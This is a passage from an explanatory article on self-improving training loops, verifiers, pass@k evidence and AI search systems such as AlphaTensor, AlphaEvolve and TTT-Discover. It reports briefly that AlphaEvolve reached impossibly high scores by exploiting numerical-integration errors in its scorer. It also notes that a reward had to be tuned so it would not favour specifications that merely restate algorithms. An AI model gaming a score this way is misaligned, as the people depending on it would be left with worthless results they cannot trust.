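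The experiment is a reason not to use machine-written text carelessly, but developers can keep the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that errors stay limited if each generation's text is added to the human text instead of replacing it. In the example, the sentence about the bird would then stay in the training data for every generation.

The other remedy, which Song and colleagues also discuss, is filtering with a verifier. Plain copying adds no information about which answers are good, so errors build up, but a reliable check adds some in every round, as the rules of the game did for AlphaZero. Still, a verifier preserves only the qualities it measures. The proofs in a training set could all be correct and still become more alike, so loops that use a verifier also need a way to keep their problems and solutions varied.

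### Tasks without a reliable check

Some tasks are hard to check only because checking them is expensive. A reader's comment on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates these from other hard-to-check tasks and predicts that AI will automate the expensive ones much sooner. For example, a laboratory can find out whether a new battery material works, and more money would pay for more tests, though each may take weeks. But more money won't settle which of two novels is better if competent readers disagree.

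Developers might not need to check answers to such tasks if training on checkable tasks also improves performance on them. There is good evidence that skills carry over between checkable tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained on code and saw gains in mathematics. Huang, Yu and colleagues trained on mathematics, and average scores on general reasoning tests rose by 3.81 points for one model and 3.65 for another. In the ten-round experiment by Li and colleagues, the Qwen model's questions were all mathematical, but its best averages in both programming and general reasoning were about four points above the starting model's. The original R-Zero improved by only half a point in programming.

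However, the general reasoning tests also have definite answers, which is how the researchers could score them. The results don't show that training on mathematics makes a model better at giving career advice or writing fiction. Such tasks lack a reliable check, which makes transfer to them hard to measure as well as hard to train for. Most of the starting models were base models, so, as in the games experiment by Molfetta and colleagues, much of the gain may come from learning how to answer test questions.

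The alternative is to build a check from human or machine judgement. A *rubric* divides one vague judgement into several narrower ones. For medical advice, it might give points for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction, recommending the right test and admitting what is uncertain. A judge model decides which points an answer earns, and the share it earns is its reward, which gives the loop a graded score. The image checker in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* scores descriptions this way, so a description with six correct claims out of eight gets 0.75.

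Rubrics reward only what their writers thought of. An answer can earn every point and still be bad advice because of something the rubric leaves out, and an original answer may earn few points. Silver and Sutton's objection to human scoring also applies to rubrics.

A model judge without a rubric is more flexible, and in some settings it already extends the loop. For example, the solver that Li and colleagues taught to reject invalid questions helped the loop improve for ten rounds instead of three. Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own even when they can't match it. If those preferences are right, they could guide a model towards better writing than it now produces.

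*J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge as a third role in the loop, along with the questioner and the solver. The judge could then keep up as the solver improves, whereas a fixed judge would eventually fall behind. But models that learn from one another can also come to share the same mistakes, and as in the example with the 5% error rate, further rounds don't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. Correcting it takes information from outside the loop, such as an expert's assessment or a patient's outcome, which is usually slow or expensive to get on these tasks.

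## Does reinforcement learning make new problems solvable?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, even with a perfect verifier, makes new problems solvable for a language model or only makes the model more reliable. In the pass@k experiments by Yue and colleagues, the starting model caught up with the trained model when given enough attempts, which supports the view that training only improves reliability. The trained model has stayed ahead in some later experiments but not in others.

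### Longer training and new combinations of skills

Within weeks, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) replied to Yue and colleagues in *ProRL*, arguing that most experiments stop training too early and cover too few kinds of task. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Long training tends to make a model's answers so uniform that it stops learning. To prevent this, they penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself and periodically updated that copy to match the current model.

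On some tasks, the trained model outperformed the starting model at every number of attempts tested, and it solved puzzles that the starting model never solved. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. In areas of mathematics where the starting model already did well, the trained model sometimes solved a narrower range of problems. Wu and colleagues later allowed far more attempts per problem and found that the problems the model could no longer solve outnumbered those it had become able to solve, though it still outperformed the starting model on two kinds of puzzle.

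Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a more controlled task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that transform a piece of text, so these functions could not have been in the starting model's training data. For example, one function might reverse the text and another double every letter. The model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs that had not appeared in this training, and longer chains. Training on the same data by plain imitation did not have this effect.

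The starting model had already learned every function, as a sceptic can point out, but a combination of them could still have been beyond it. Most mathematical proofs also combine known steps, and finding the right combination can be the hard part.

### A trained model that stays ahead

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest lead at large k. Its models read a programming problem in ordinary language and write a formal specification of it in Lean. A specification defines which inputs are valid and what makes an output correct, without giving a method for computing it. For sorting, it would require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each at least as large as the one before. An attempt passes if Lean compiles it, it correctly classifies a fixed set of test cases, and language-model judges approve it.

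The researchers started with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights that solved only 14.3% of the 300 test problems in four attempts. They fine-tuned it on 19,492 examples. Kimi K3, a stronger model, produced about two thirds of them by writing and repairing specifications and programs, and the rest came from expert iteration. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning for a single pass through 13,637 other tasks.

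Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's success rate on single attempts from 18.7% to 65.7%. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 85.7% of the problems, and the final model, trained further with reinforcement learning, solved 96.3%. The final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. With only eight attempts per problem, the final model solved 88.2%, more than the fine-tuned model solved with 256.

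The comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because both models had learned from the same examples. It does not show what the original Qwen model could do with 256 attempts, because Wang and colleagues gave it only four. Fine-tuning had damaged the model's other abilities. Its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 84.1% to 31.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.3%. Some of the lead may therefore come from restoring reasoning that the original model already had.

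The final model also outperformed Kimi K3, the larger model that was the main source of its training examples. In single attempts, the final model solved 65.7% of the problems and Kimi K3 solved 43.8%. With four attempts, they were almost equal, at 84.3% and 83.7%. On this test, the smaller model was therefore more reliable, but it solved hardly any more problems than Kimi K3 when both had four attempts.

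A likely reason for the success is that the reward gives partial credit. An attempt that doesn't compile earns 0.1, one that fails a test earns 0.2, one that fails only the judges' final quality check earns 0.4, and a full pass earns 1. Suppose that of eight attempts, five don't compile, two fail a test and one fails only the final check. A pass-or-fail reward would give all eight a 0, so the model would learn nothing from them. With partial credit, the average is about 0.16, and training favours the attempt that came closest.

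No attempt passed in 37% of the groups of specification attempts, but partial credit still distinguished better from worse attempts in 88% of those groups. The amount of partial credit needs to be set carefully. Some attempts restate an algorithm instead of specifying the result. They pass the tests but earn only 0.1, because a reward of 0.3 would have made training encourage them whenever no attempt fully passed.

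### Where the gain in single attempts comes from

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examines what changes when a model's single-attempt score rises. It compares 20 published models (1.5 to 32 billion weights) with their starting models, all of which could already reason at length. It divides each gain into *finishing* (completing more answers within the length limit), *reliability* (being right more often in the answers it completes) and *reach* (solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight completed attempts).

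Leaving reach aside, let f be the share of attempts that finish and r the share of finished attempts that are right, with f′ and r′ the values after training. The gain is then

f′r′ − fr = (f′ − f) · r′ + f · (r′ − r)

The first term is the gain from finishing and the second is the gain from reliability. Suppose training raises f from 50% to 80% and r from 60% to 65%. The score rises from 30% to 52%, and 19.5 of the 22 points come from finishing. A reader who saw only the two scores might think the model had become much better at reasoning.

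At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the changes Yang measured. On the problems where finishing had helped most at the shorter limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. Finishing mattered less for the 16 trained models whose starting models already finished nearly all their answers within the limit used in training. Their scores on physics problems rose by 3.2 points through reliability and only 0.2 through finishing.

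Reach (problems that only the trained model solved) added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. To estimate how much of this was luck, Yang also counted the problems that only the starting model solved, which were about as common. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and found just five real differences. The starting model solved most of the others when given more attempts.

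This method could miss some expansion for two reasons. First, the main physics set contained only problems that another model could sometimes solve, although reach was at most 1.8 points in a check on 671 unfiltered problems. Second, a problem doesn't count towards reach if the starting model ran out of tokens on any of its eight attempts, which is most likely on the hardest problems. If Yang had included these problems, the reach of ProRL v2, a later version of Nvidia's model, would have been 6.7 points.

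Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the gain from reinforcement learning in individual tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the starting model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most probable next token. This affected only about 4% of the tokens, yet the hybrid scored 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain.

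These tokens have no obvious common feature. Zhang and colleagues studied the hybrid's correct answers to problems that the starting model had failed 16 times, and found that three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Only 2.6% were opening or pause words such as "Wait", which reasoning models often write before checking their work. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its score to 13.2%. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the score to 4.5%, so the benefit seems to depend on choosing the right token at the right point.

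The experiment also tested a narrow form of sharpening, in which a model favours the answers to which it already assigns the highest probability. A sampling method that does this without training recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on an easier mathematics test, and brought no consistent improvement on the AIME. So reinforcement learning does more than this kind of sharpening, presumably because the verifier supplies information about which answers are right.

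With 256 attempts, the trained model and its starting model scored about the same, 61.4% and 61.6%, as the sceptics would predict. The hybrid scored 67.5%, which is a statistically clear lead over the trained model but not over the starting model. The hybrid's answers were more varied than the trained model's, so a loss of variety may hide some of what the trained model has learned.

### Keeping rare solutions and adding missing ones

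If training loses rare solutions, the loss may be preventable. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with GRPO on olympiad-level mathematics. The average single-attempt score rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Zhou attributes the losses to problems that the starting model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. A group of eight attempts at such a problem often contains no success, and training on easier problems can make the rare solution even rarer.

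Zhou's remedy is to decide separately for each problem whether to train on it normally. The frozen starting model first makes eight attempts at the problem. If any succeeds, GRPO proceeds as usual; otherwise, training only penalises the model for moving away from the starting model on that problem. This raised the single-attempt score to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, with similar gains in all three runs.

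Simpler remedies helped less. Holding the model close to its starting point on every problem gave a pass@256 of 70.3% but lowered the single-attempt score to 23.8%. Stopping after 300 of the 1,000 training steps gave a pass@256 of 70.2% and the same single-attempt score as the full run. Each remedy was tested in a single run. Zhou reports 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones but only 201 among all problems, so these counts may be unreliable. The benchmark scores don't depend on them.

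This method can only protect solutions that the starting model already has. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to add missing ones. They sorted training problems by how many attempts a model needed to solve them, up to 256. A stronger teacher model then wrote solutions to a few problems near or just past that limit. The researchers trained the original model on these solutions, then used GRPO to train it on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this for three rounds, with 20 to 43 teacher solutions in each.

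Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. One model initially could not solve 113 of about 1,950 training problems within 256 attempts. After three rounds, it could solve 77 of them but could no longer solve nine problems that it could solve before.

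The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from reinforcement learning, because the teacher's solutions may have contained the missing ideas. A run with the solutions but no GRPO would help separate the two. Some of the results also look odd. Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt before training, whereas Molfetta and colleagues report 73.1% for a model of the same name. Even Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had only pre-training, scored 20% in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A tight length limit could explain such a low score, and some of the improvement would then be finishing in Yang's sense. On the 2025 AIME, ordinary RLVR tripled Qwen3-8B's pass@256, from 12.2% to 36.7%, and did slightly better than the curriculum.

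### What pass@k cannot show

No realistic number of attempts can distinguish a very rare solution from an impossible one. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have only a 0.1% chance of including a solution. It would take about three million straight failures to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below one in a million. At 6,500 tokens per answer, that is roughly 20 billion tokens for one problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures show only that the success rate is probably below 1.2%.

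A lead at k = 256 is therefore weaker evidence of a new ability than it may seem. Suppose the starting model solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts and training raises this to 1%. This only sharpens an existing ability, but it raises the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 40% to 92%. The same could be true of many of the 33 problems that only the final specification model solved. The fine-tuned model's score was still rising with more attempts, gaining 2.7 points between 128 and 256. The result does show that the fine-tuned model would need more than 256 attempts to match what the final model achieves with eight.

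The test also favours the starting model because lucky guesses count as solutions on the AIME, and more varied guesses are more likely to include the right number. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the starting model gave 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR looks better if an attempt counts only when its reasoning is also correct. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming.

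A large k also increases the effect of a verifier's errors. If a verifier accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers, a model that can't solve a problem still has a 23% chance of seeming to solve it in 256 attempts. This matters for the specification results because they depend partly on model judges. Experts who reviewed 100 accepted specifications found errors in ten of them. False passes may have raised both models' scores, so their effect on the gap is unclear.

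The same number of attempts can also take different amounts of computation. In the AIME experiment, the trained model's answers were about twice as long as the starting model's, so the starting model could have made about twice as many attempts with the same computation. On specifications, the final model's answers were half as long as the fine-tuned model's, so its lead is more impressive because it used less computation.

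### What seems to decide the outcome

| Experiment | Starting model, pass@256 | After ordinary RLVR | With the method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, AIME | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% (hybrid of both models) |
| Zhou, olympiad mathematics | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% (protection of rarely solved problems) |
| Cai and colleagues, average of five models on three tests | 49.0% | 48.5% | 58.8% (teacher solutions and selected problems) |
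| Wang and colleagues, specifications | 85.7% (fine-tuned) | | 96.3% (partial credit) |

Standard RLVR with a pass-or-fail reward hardly changed average pass@256 in any of the three mathematics experiments. All the larger gains came from changes to the training or to the way the models generated answers. This suggests that the sceptics are roughly right about standard RLVR on familiar mathematics, but that their result doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general.

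One condition is that the tasks have the right difficulty, so that groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. With a success rate of p and eight attempts, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8

It is 99% when p is 50% but only 0.8% when p is 0.1%. Partial credit can make harder tasks usable, as it did for specifications. Teacher solutions can too, by raising p. Hints don't always help, though. *QuestA* and *KnowRL*, two training methods that give the model hints on hard problems, had a reach of at most 1.8 points in Yang's comparison.

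Familiarity also seems to matter. Models such as Qwen have already seen a great deal of competition mathematics, so reinforcement learning may have little left to add there except reliability. Trained models have most clearly stayed ahead on specifications in Lean, Nvidia's puzzles and the invented text functions, which were less familiar. The sceptics' central argument concerns the problems a model trains on. All the tests described here used problems the models had not trained on, so any improvement came from practice on other problems. A model that learns to combine skills on easy problems may then solve a hard one it has never solved.

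The effect of longer training is less clear. Nvidia's researchers credited it with expanding what their model could solve, but in experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Zhou, it made models lose rare solutions. Across Yang's 20 models, the number of training steps had almost no correlation with reach on problems that one model solved at least half the time and the other never did. The specification model needed only 208 steps. Long training probably helps only if the model's answers stay varied and it can still learn from the tasks.

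All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the strongest models. In Yang's comparison, reach on physics was between −0.7 and +0.7 points for models with up to 4 billion weights, and between +0.9 and +1.3 points for those with 7 billion or more. Larger models may gain slightly more, but the comparison included few of them, and the largest model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 when answers were checked in a different way. Leading companies can also use far more computation and a wider range of tasks than these studies did. Outsiders can't repeat the test on most of those companies' models because it requires the version from before reinforcement learning, which the companies rarely release.

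## Algorithms and constructions that no human had found

The pass@k experiments used problems with known answers, so they couldn't show whether a system had gone beyond human knowledge. A better test is a problem where people have only a best answer so far, such as the shortest method or largest arrangement yet found, and where a computer can score any new candidate. A machine that produces a higher-scoring candidate has found something new. Sometimes a system can do this by search alone, without updating the model's weights.

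### Counterexamples built one edge at a time

An early example comes from graph theory. A graph is a set of points, some of them connected by lines called edges. Under many conjectures, some quantity never falls below a certain value in any graph, so a single graph where it does disproves the conjecture. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, trained a small network to look for such graphs. The network includes or leaves out each possible edge in turn, which takes 171 decisions for a graph with 19 points. In every round it builds many graphs, a program scores them, and training makes the decisions behind the best ones more probable. The network starts with no examples, so this is a simple form of the loop.

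One conjecture concerned the sum of a graph's largest eigenvalue (which tends to be higher when points have many connections) and its matching number (the most edges one can pick with no two sharing a point). According to the conjecture, this sum is at least √(n − 1) + 1 for a graph with n points, or about 5.24 for 19 points. The network found a 19-point graph with a sum of 5.16 after about 5,000 rounds, which typically take a few hours on an ordinary PC. Wagner then learned that another mathematician, Stevanović, had already disproved the conjecture with a graph of 600 points. The network may also have been unnecessary, since *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) reports that search methods without a neural network refuted the same conjecture within seconds.

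To disprove another conjecture, Wagner needed a graph that scored below zero, but the network's best graph scored about 0.4. Its shape, a long path with a star near the middle, suggested what to try, and Wagner built a counterexample with 203 points himself. According to Quanta Magazine's *In New Math Proofs, Artificial Intelligence Plays to Win*, he tried the program on dozens of problems and solved four, none of which he considered very important.

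*PatternBoost* (2024) adds a search step to this kind of loop. An ordinary local search improves each candidate through small changes, a transformer trains on the best results, and the local search starts again from candidates the transformer generates. This often works better than local search alone, and it disproved a conjecture that had stood for 30 years.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The best-known machine-found algorithms multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Computers do this constantly, for example to run neural networks. Let the entries of two 2×2 matrices, read row by row, be a, b, c, d and e, f, g, h. The top left entry of their product is ae + bg. The other three entries also take two multiplications each, so the obvious method needs eight. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. It calculates the top left entry as

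(a + d)(e + h) + d(g − e) − (a + b)h + (b − d)(g + h)

When these products are multiplied out, everything cancels except ae + bg. This entry takes four multiplications instead of the usual two, but the other entries reuse three of the four products and need only three new ones.

The same method works when a, b and the other entries are matrices. A 4×4 matrix can be split into four 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 block multiplications. Each of those takes 7 multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49 instead of 64.

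To search for a better method, a computer needs an exact description of the task. For 4×4 matrices, this is a three-dimensional table T with 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. The cell T(i, j, k) is 1 if entry k of the product includes entry i of the first matrix times entry j of the second, and 0 otherwise. Each multiplication in a method like Strassen's combines entries of the first matrix with some coefficients u, combines entries of the second with coefficients v, and adds the result to entries of the product with coefficients w. A *decomposition* is a list of R such multiplications that together produce the whole table:

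T(i, j, k) = Σ u(i) · v(j) · w(k)

The sum runs over all R multiplications, each with its own u, v and w. Any list of these triples that satisfies the equation in every cell is a correct algorithm with R multiplications.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turns the search for a decomposition into a single-player game, as *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) explains. The game starts with the table T. In each move, the player chooses u, v and w and subtracts u(i)v(j)w(k) from every cell. When all cells are zero, the player has found an algorithm, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications it uses. As in AlphaZero, a network guides a tree search and then trains on the results. Even if every coefficient is 0 or 1, each turn has about 280 trillion possible moves, far more than in Go.

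Few sequences of moves reach zero, so the network also trains on artificial examples. These are easy to make, because adding up a few randomly chosen moves gives a starting table with a known solution. *OpenTensor* (2024), which reproduces AlphaTensor, uses a modified version of this technique.

Checking a decomposition is much easier than finding one. With 47 multiplications and 4,096 cells, the check takes fewer than 200,000 small calculations, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. No further tests are necessary, because the equation doesn't depend on the numbers in the matrices.

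AlphaTensor trained for a week on 64 TPUs and found a method with 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. It also improved the records for more than 70 larger sizes by combining its methods for small matrices, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat another of its records, reducing the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95.

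DeepMind used a similar loop in AlphaDev (2023), where each move adds a processor instruction to a short sorting program. The score depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it is. AlphaDev shortened the best human program for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17, and the one for five numbers from 46 to 42, but found nothing shorter for four. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted its programs. Within two months, Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster program for three numbers.

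### Evolutionary search with a fixed language model

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, keep a collection of programs. A language model receives some of the better ones and writes modified versions, another program runs and scores these, and the best join the collection. The collection improves, but the language model's weights never change, so both systems use repeated search without training.

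FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions per dimension, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set with 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. FunSearch needed millions of samples from the language model and changed only 10 to 20 lines of code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from a stronger model, Gemini 2.0.

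According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve rewrote a numerical optimisation program over 15 rounds of changes. The new program searched for ways to decompose matrix multiplication and found one that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, some of which may involve complex numbers (numbers that can include multiples of √−1). The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that each complex multiplication takes three ordinary ones. For matrices of ordinary numbers, the method could therefore take between 50 and 144 multiplications, more than the 49 in Strassen's. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon provided a method that needs only 48 and avoids complex numbers.

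For ordinary numbers, however, people had known how to manage with 48 multiplications since 1968. Shmuel Winograd's method uses the identity

ae + bg = (a + g)(b + e) − ab − eg

The products ab and eg each involve only one of the two matrices, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices, Winograd's method therefore takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. But the identity requires bg to equal gb, which holds for numbers but generally not for matrices, so the method doesn't work on blocks. AlphaEvolve's method does work on blocks, so a program can apply it repeatedly to larger matrices. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each of the six levels reduces the total by about 12%.

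This saving may not make programs faster. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that uses 204 additions and other simple operations besides the 48 multiplications, and does not report a measured speedup.

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to the theory of multiplying very large matrices. Theorists measure progress by an exponent ω, where multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most 2.81, and methods too slow for practical use had lowered this bound to 2.371339 by 2025. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve helped design a better optimisation program that lowered the bound to 2.371177. This improvement is about as large as most of those from the past 40 years, but according to the paper, larger ones will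 probably need new mathematical ideas.

### Successes and failures on dozens of problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best-known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One improvement was on the kissing problem, which is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. Davis doubted that this was an interesting advance, since one of the two earlier papers to reach 592 did so by studying geometric symmetries in general. He also criticised the team for publishing only the problems on which AlphaEvolve had set a record.

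*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues, reports on all 67 problems they tried. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best-known answer in most cases, improved it in several and fell short in others. They usually had the language model write search programs instead of answers. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, so one call to the language model can lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

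Expert advice made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. One problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. A set's score is its size squared divided by n, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 by itself, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a known family of sets. In another problem, it found much better constructions as soon as the researchers told it that such constructions were possible.

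Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours to set up a typical problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The method doesn't depend on Google's models. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### Training on the problem itself

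In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) added training to the search. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on a single problem. In each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 solutions, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights. A run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore has the model start from earlier solutions instead of from scratch. It selects them with a formula much like AlphaZero's, except that the value term, Q, is the best result reached from a solution instead of the average.

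Second, training concentrates on the best attempts. Suppose four attempts score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares each score with the average of 2.5, so it encourages both the 3 and the 4. TTT-Discover instead gives an attempt with score R the advantage

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group) − 1

With β = 2, the four advantages are −0.99, −0.94, −0.53 and +2.46, so training reinforces only the best attempt. The method adjusts β during training, because a high β makes the early steps unstable and a low β gives too little guidance later.

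The table compares results on three problems. The first, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, is to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a number in one group and a number in the other occurs too often. The other two concern the curve produced by combining a function with itself in a certain way. In all three, a candidate solution is a list of heights that defines a step function, and a short calculation gives its score.

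| Problem | Best human result | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | 25,600 independent samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50530 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.8962 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

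The independent samples come from gpt-oss-120b without further training or access to earlier solutions. They beat AlphaEvolve on the first problem, so TTT-Discover's lead there is partly due to the model it started with. On the second problem, they did not match the human record. The human record on the third problem comes from Boyer and Li, who beat AlphaEvolve's first result with a standard optimisation method. AlphaEvolve then beat their result in a longer run, and TTT-Discover did not match AlphaEvolve's new result.

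Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they attempted. There were nine, counting different sizes and hardware versions of the same task as one, and TTT-Discover set a new record on six. Those six were the first two in the table, a program for graphics chips (GPUs), two past programming contests and a method for removing noise from genetic measurements. In one contest, it narrowly beat the best human, by 567,062 points to 566,997, and it had started from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth. TTT-Discover tied the record for packing circles into a square, and on a second GPU program it did not significantly beat the best human entry.

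### What training added to search

To test whether the new record required training, Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the first GPU task with parts of the method removed. All versions generated the same number of solutions. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training | Starts from earlier solutions? | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Favours the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
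| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Raises the average score | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favours the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |

Training alone hardly helped. Search that built on earlier solutions cut the time by more than half but did not beat the best human. Adding training that favours the best attempts cut the remaining time by 42%, while adding training that raises the average score made almost no difference. On this task, the loop of search and training therefore found a program that neither found alone.

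This comparison covers only one task, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions. Training also takes computation in addition to that used to write the solutions. Training made less difference on the genetic measurements. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with fixed weights, scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two data sets, while TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73 with the same language model. A length limit cut off many of OpenEvolve's answers, which may have lowered its scores.

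In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), models trained on code-writing tasks peaked after one or two steps and then got worse. The paper suggests that such training stops helping early when most attempts earn informative scores, but that rare discoveries may need longer exploration. It used ordinary GRPO and 320 attempts, while TTT-Discover used 25,600, so the two results don't contradict each other.

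TTT-Discover's training also has a narrower purpose than AlphaZero's. It aims to solve a single problem, and the experiments don't show whether the model would then do better on a different one.

### What these problems have in common

Nearly all these problems have a graded score. In the kissing problem, Georgiev and colleagues added up how much the 593 spheres overlapped, so AlphaEvolve could make progress by reducing the total. Checking only whether the spheres fit without overlapping would have rejected almost every arrangement. TTT-Discover does not yet work with pass-or-fail scores.

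The scores are also quick to calculate, and the answers are compact. For example, an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions is a list of 6,523 numbers. FunSearch needed a score within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computation on one candidate if many machines share the work, but most laboratory experiments are still ruled out.

Even on suitable problems, such methods usually find a good solution without proving that no better one exists. An arrangement of 593 spheres, for example, doesn't rule out one of 594. The best proven upper limit in 11 dimensions is 868, and lowering it requires a different kind of argument, which AlphaEvolve was not set up to find.

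A faulty score can make the results worthless. On one of the first problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve got impossibly high scores by producing highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the numerical integration. Even an accurate score can measure the wrong thing. TTT-Discover's GPU program stores some numbers at low precision, which the contest allowed, but the organisers warned that this could cause errors in real use. A biologist who reviewed the noise-removal method cautioned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insights.

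Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. It can still give people ideas, as Wagner's network did. For one problem, AlphaEvolve found a promising construction that was too complicated to analyse easily. The researchers simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability and obtained a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best.

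## The open mathematical problems attacked by AI in 2026

AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover need a program that can score every candidate answer. Many open problems instead require a proof, which usually gets no credit until it is complete. In 2026, general-purpose language models began to write proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. By late November, people at OpenAI and Anthropic had claimed full or partial solutions to three of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before.

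Mathematicians had been wary of such claims since October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Paul Erdős's open problems. According to Live in the Future (2026), Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found solutions that were already published. A proof checker can't catch this kind of mistake, because it tests whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

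### The unit distance problem

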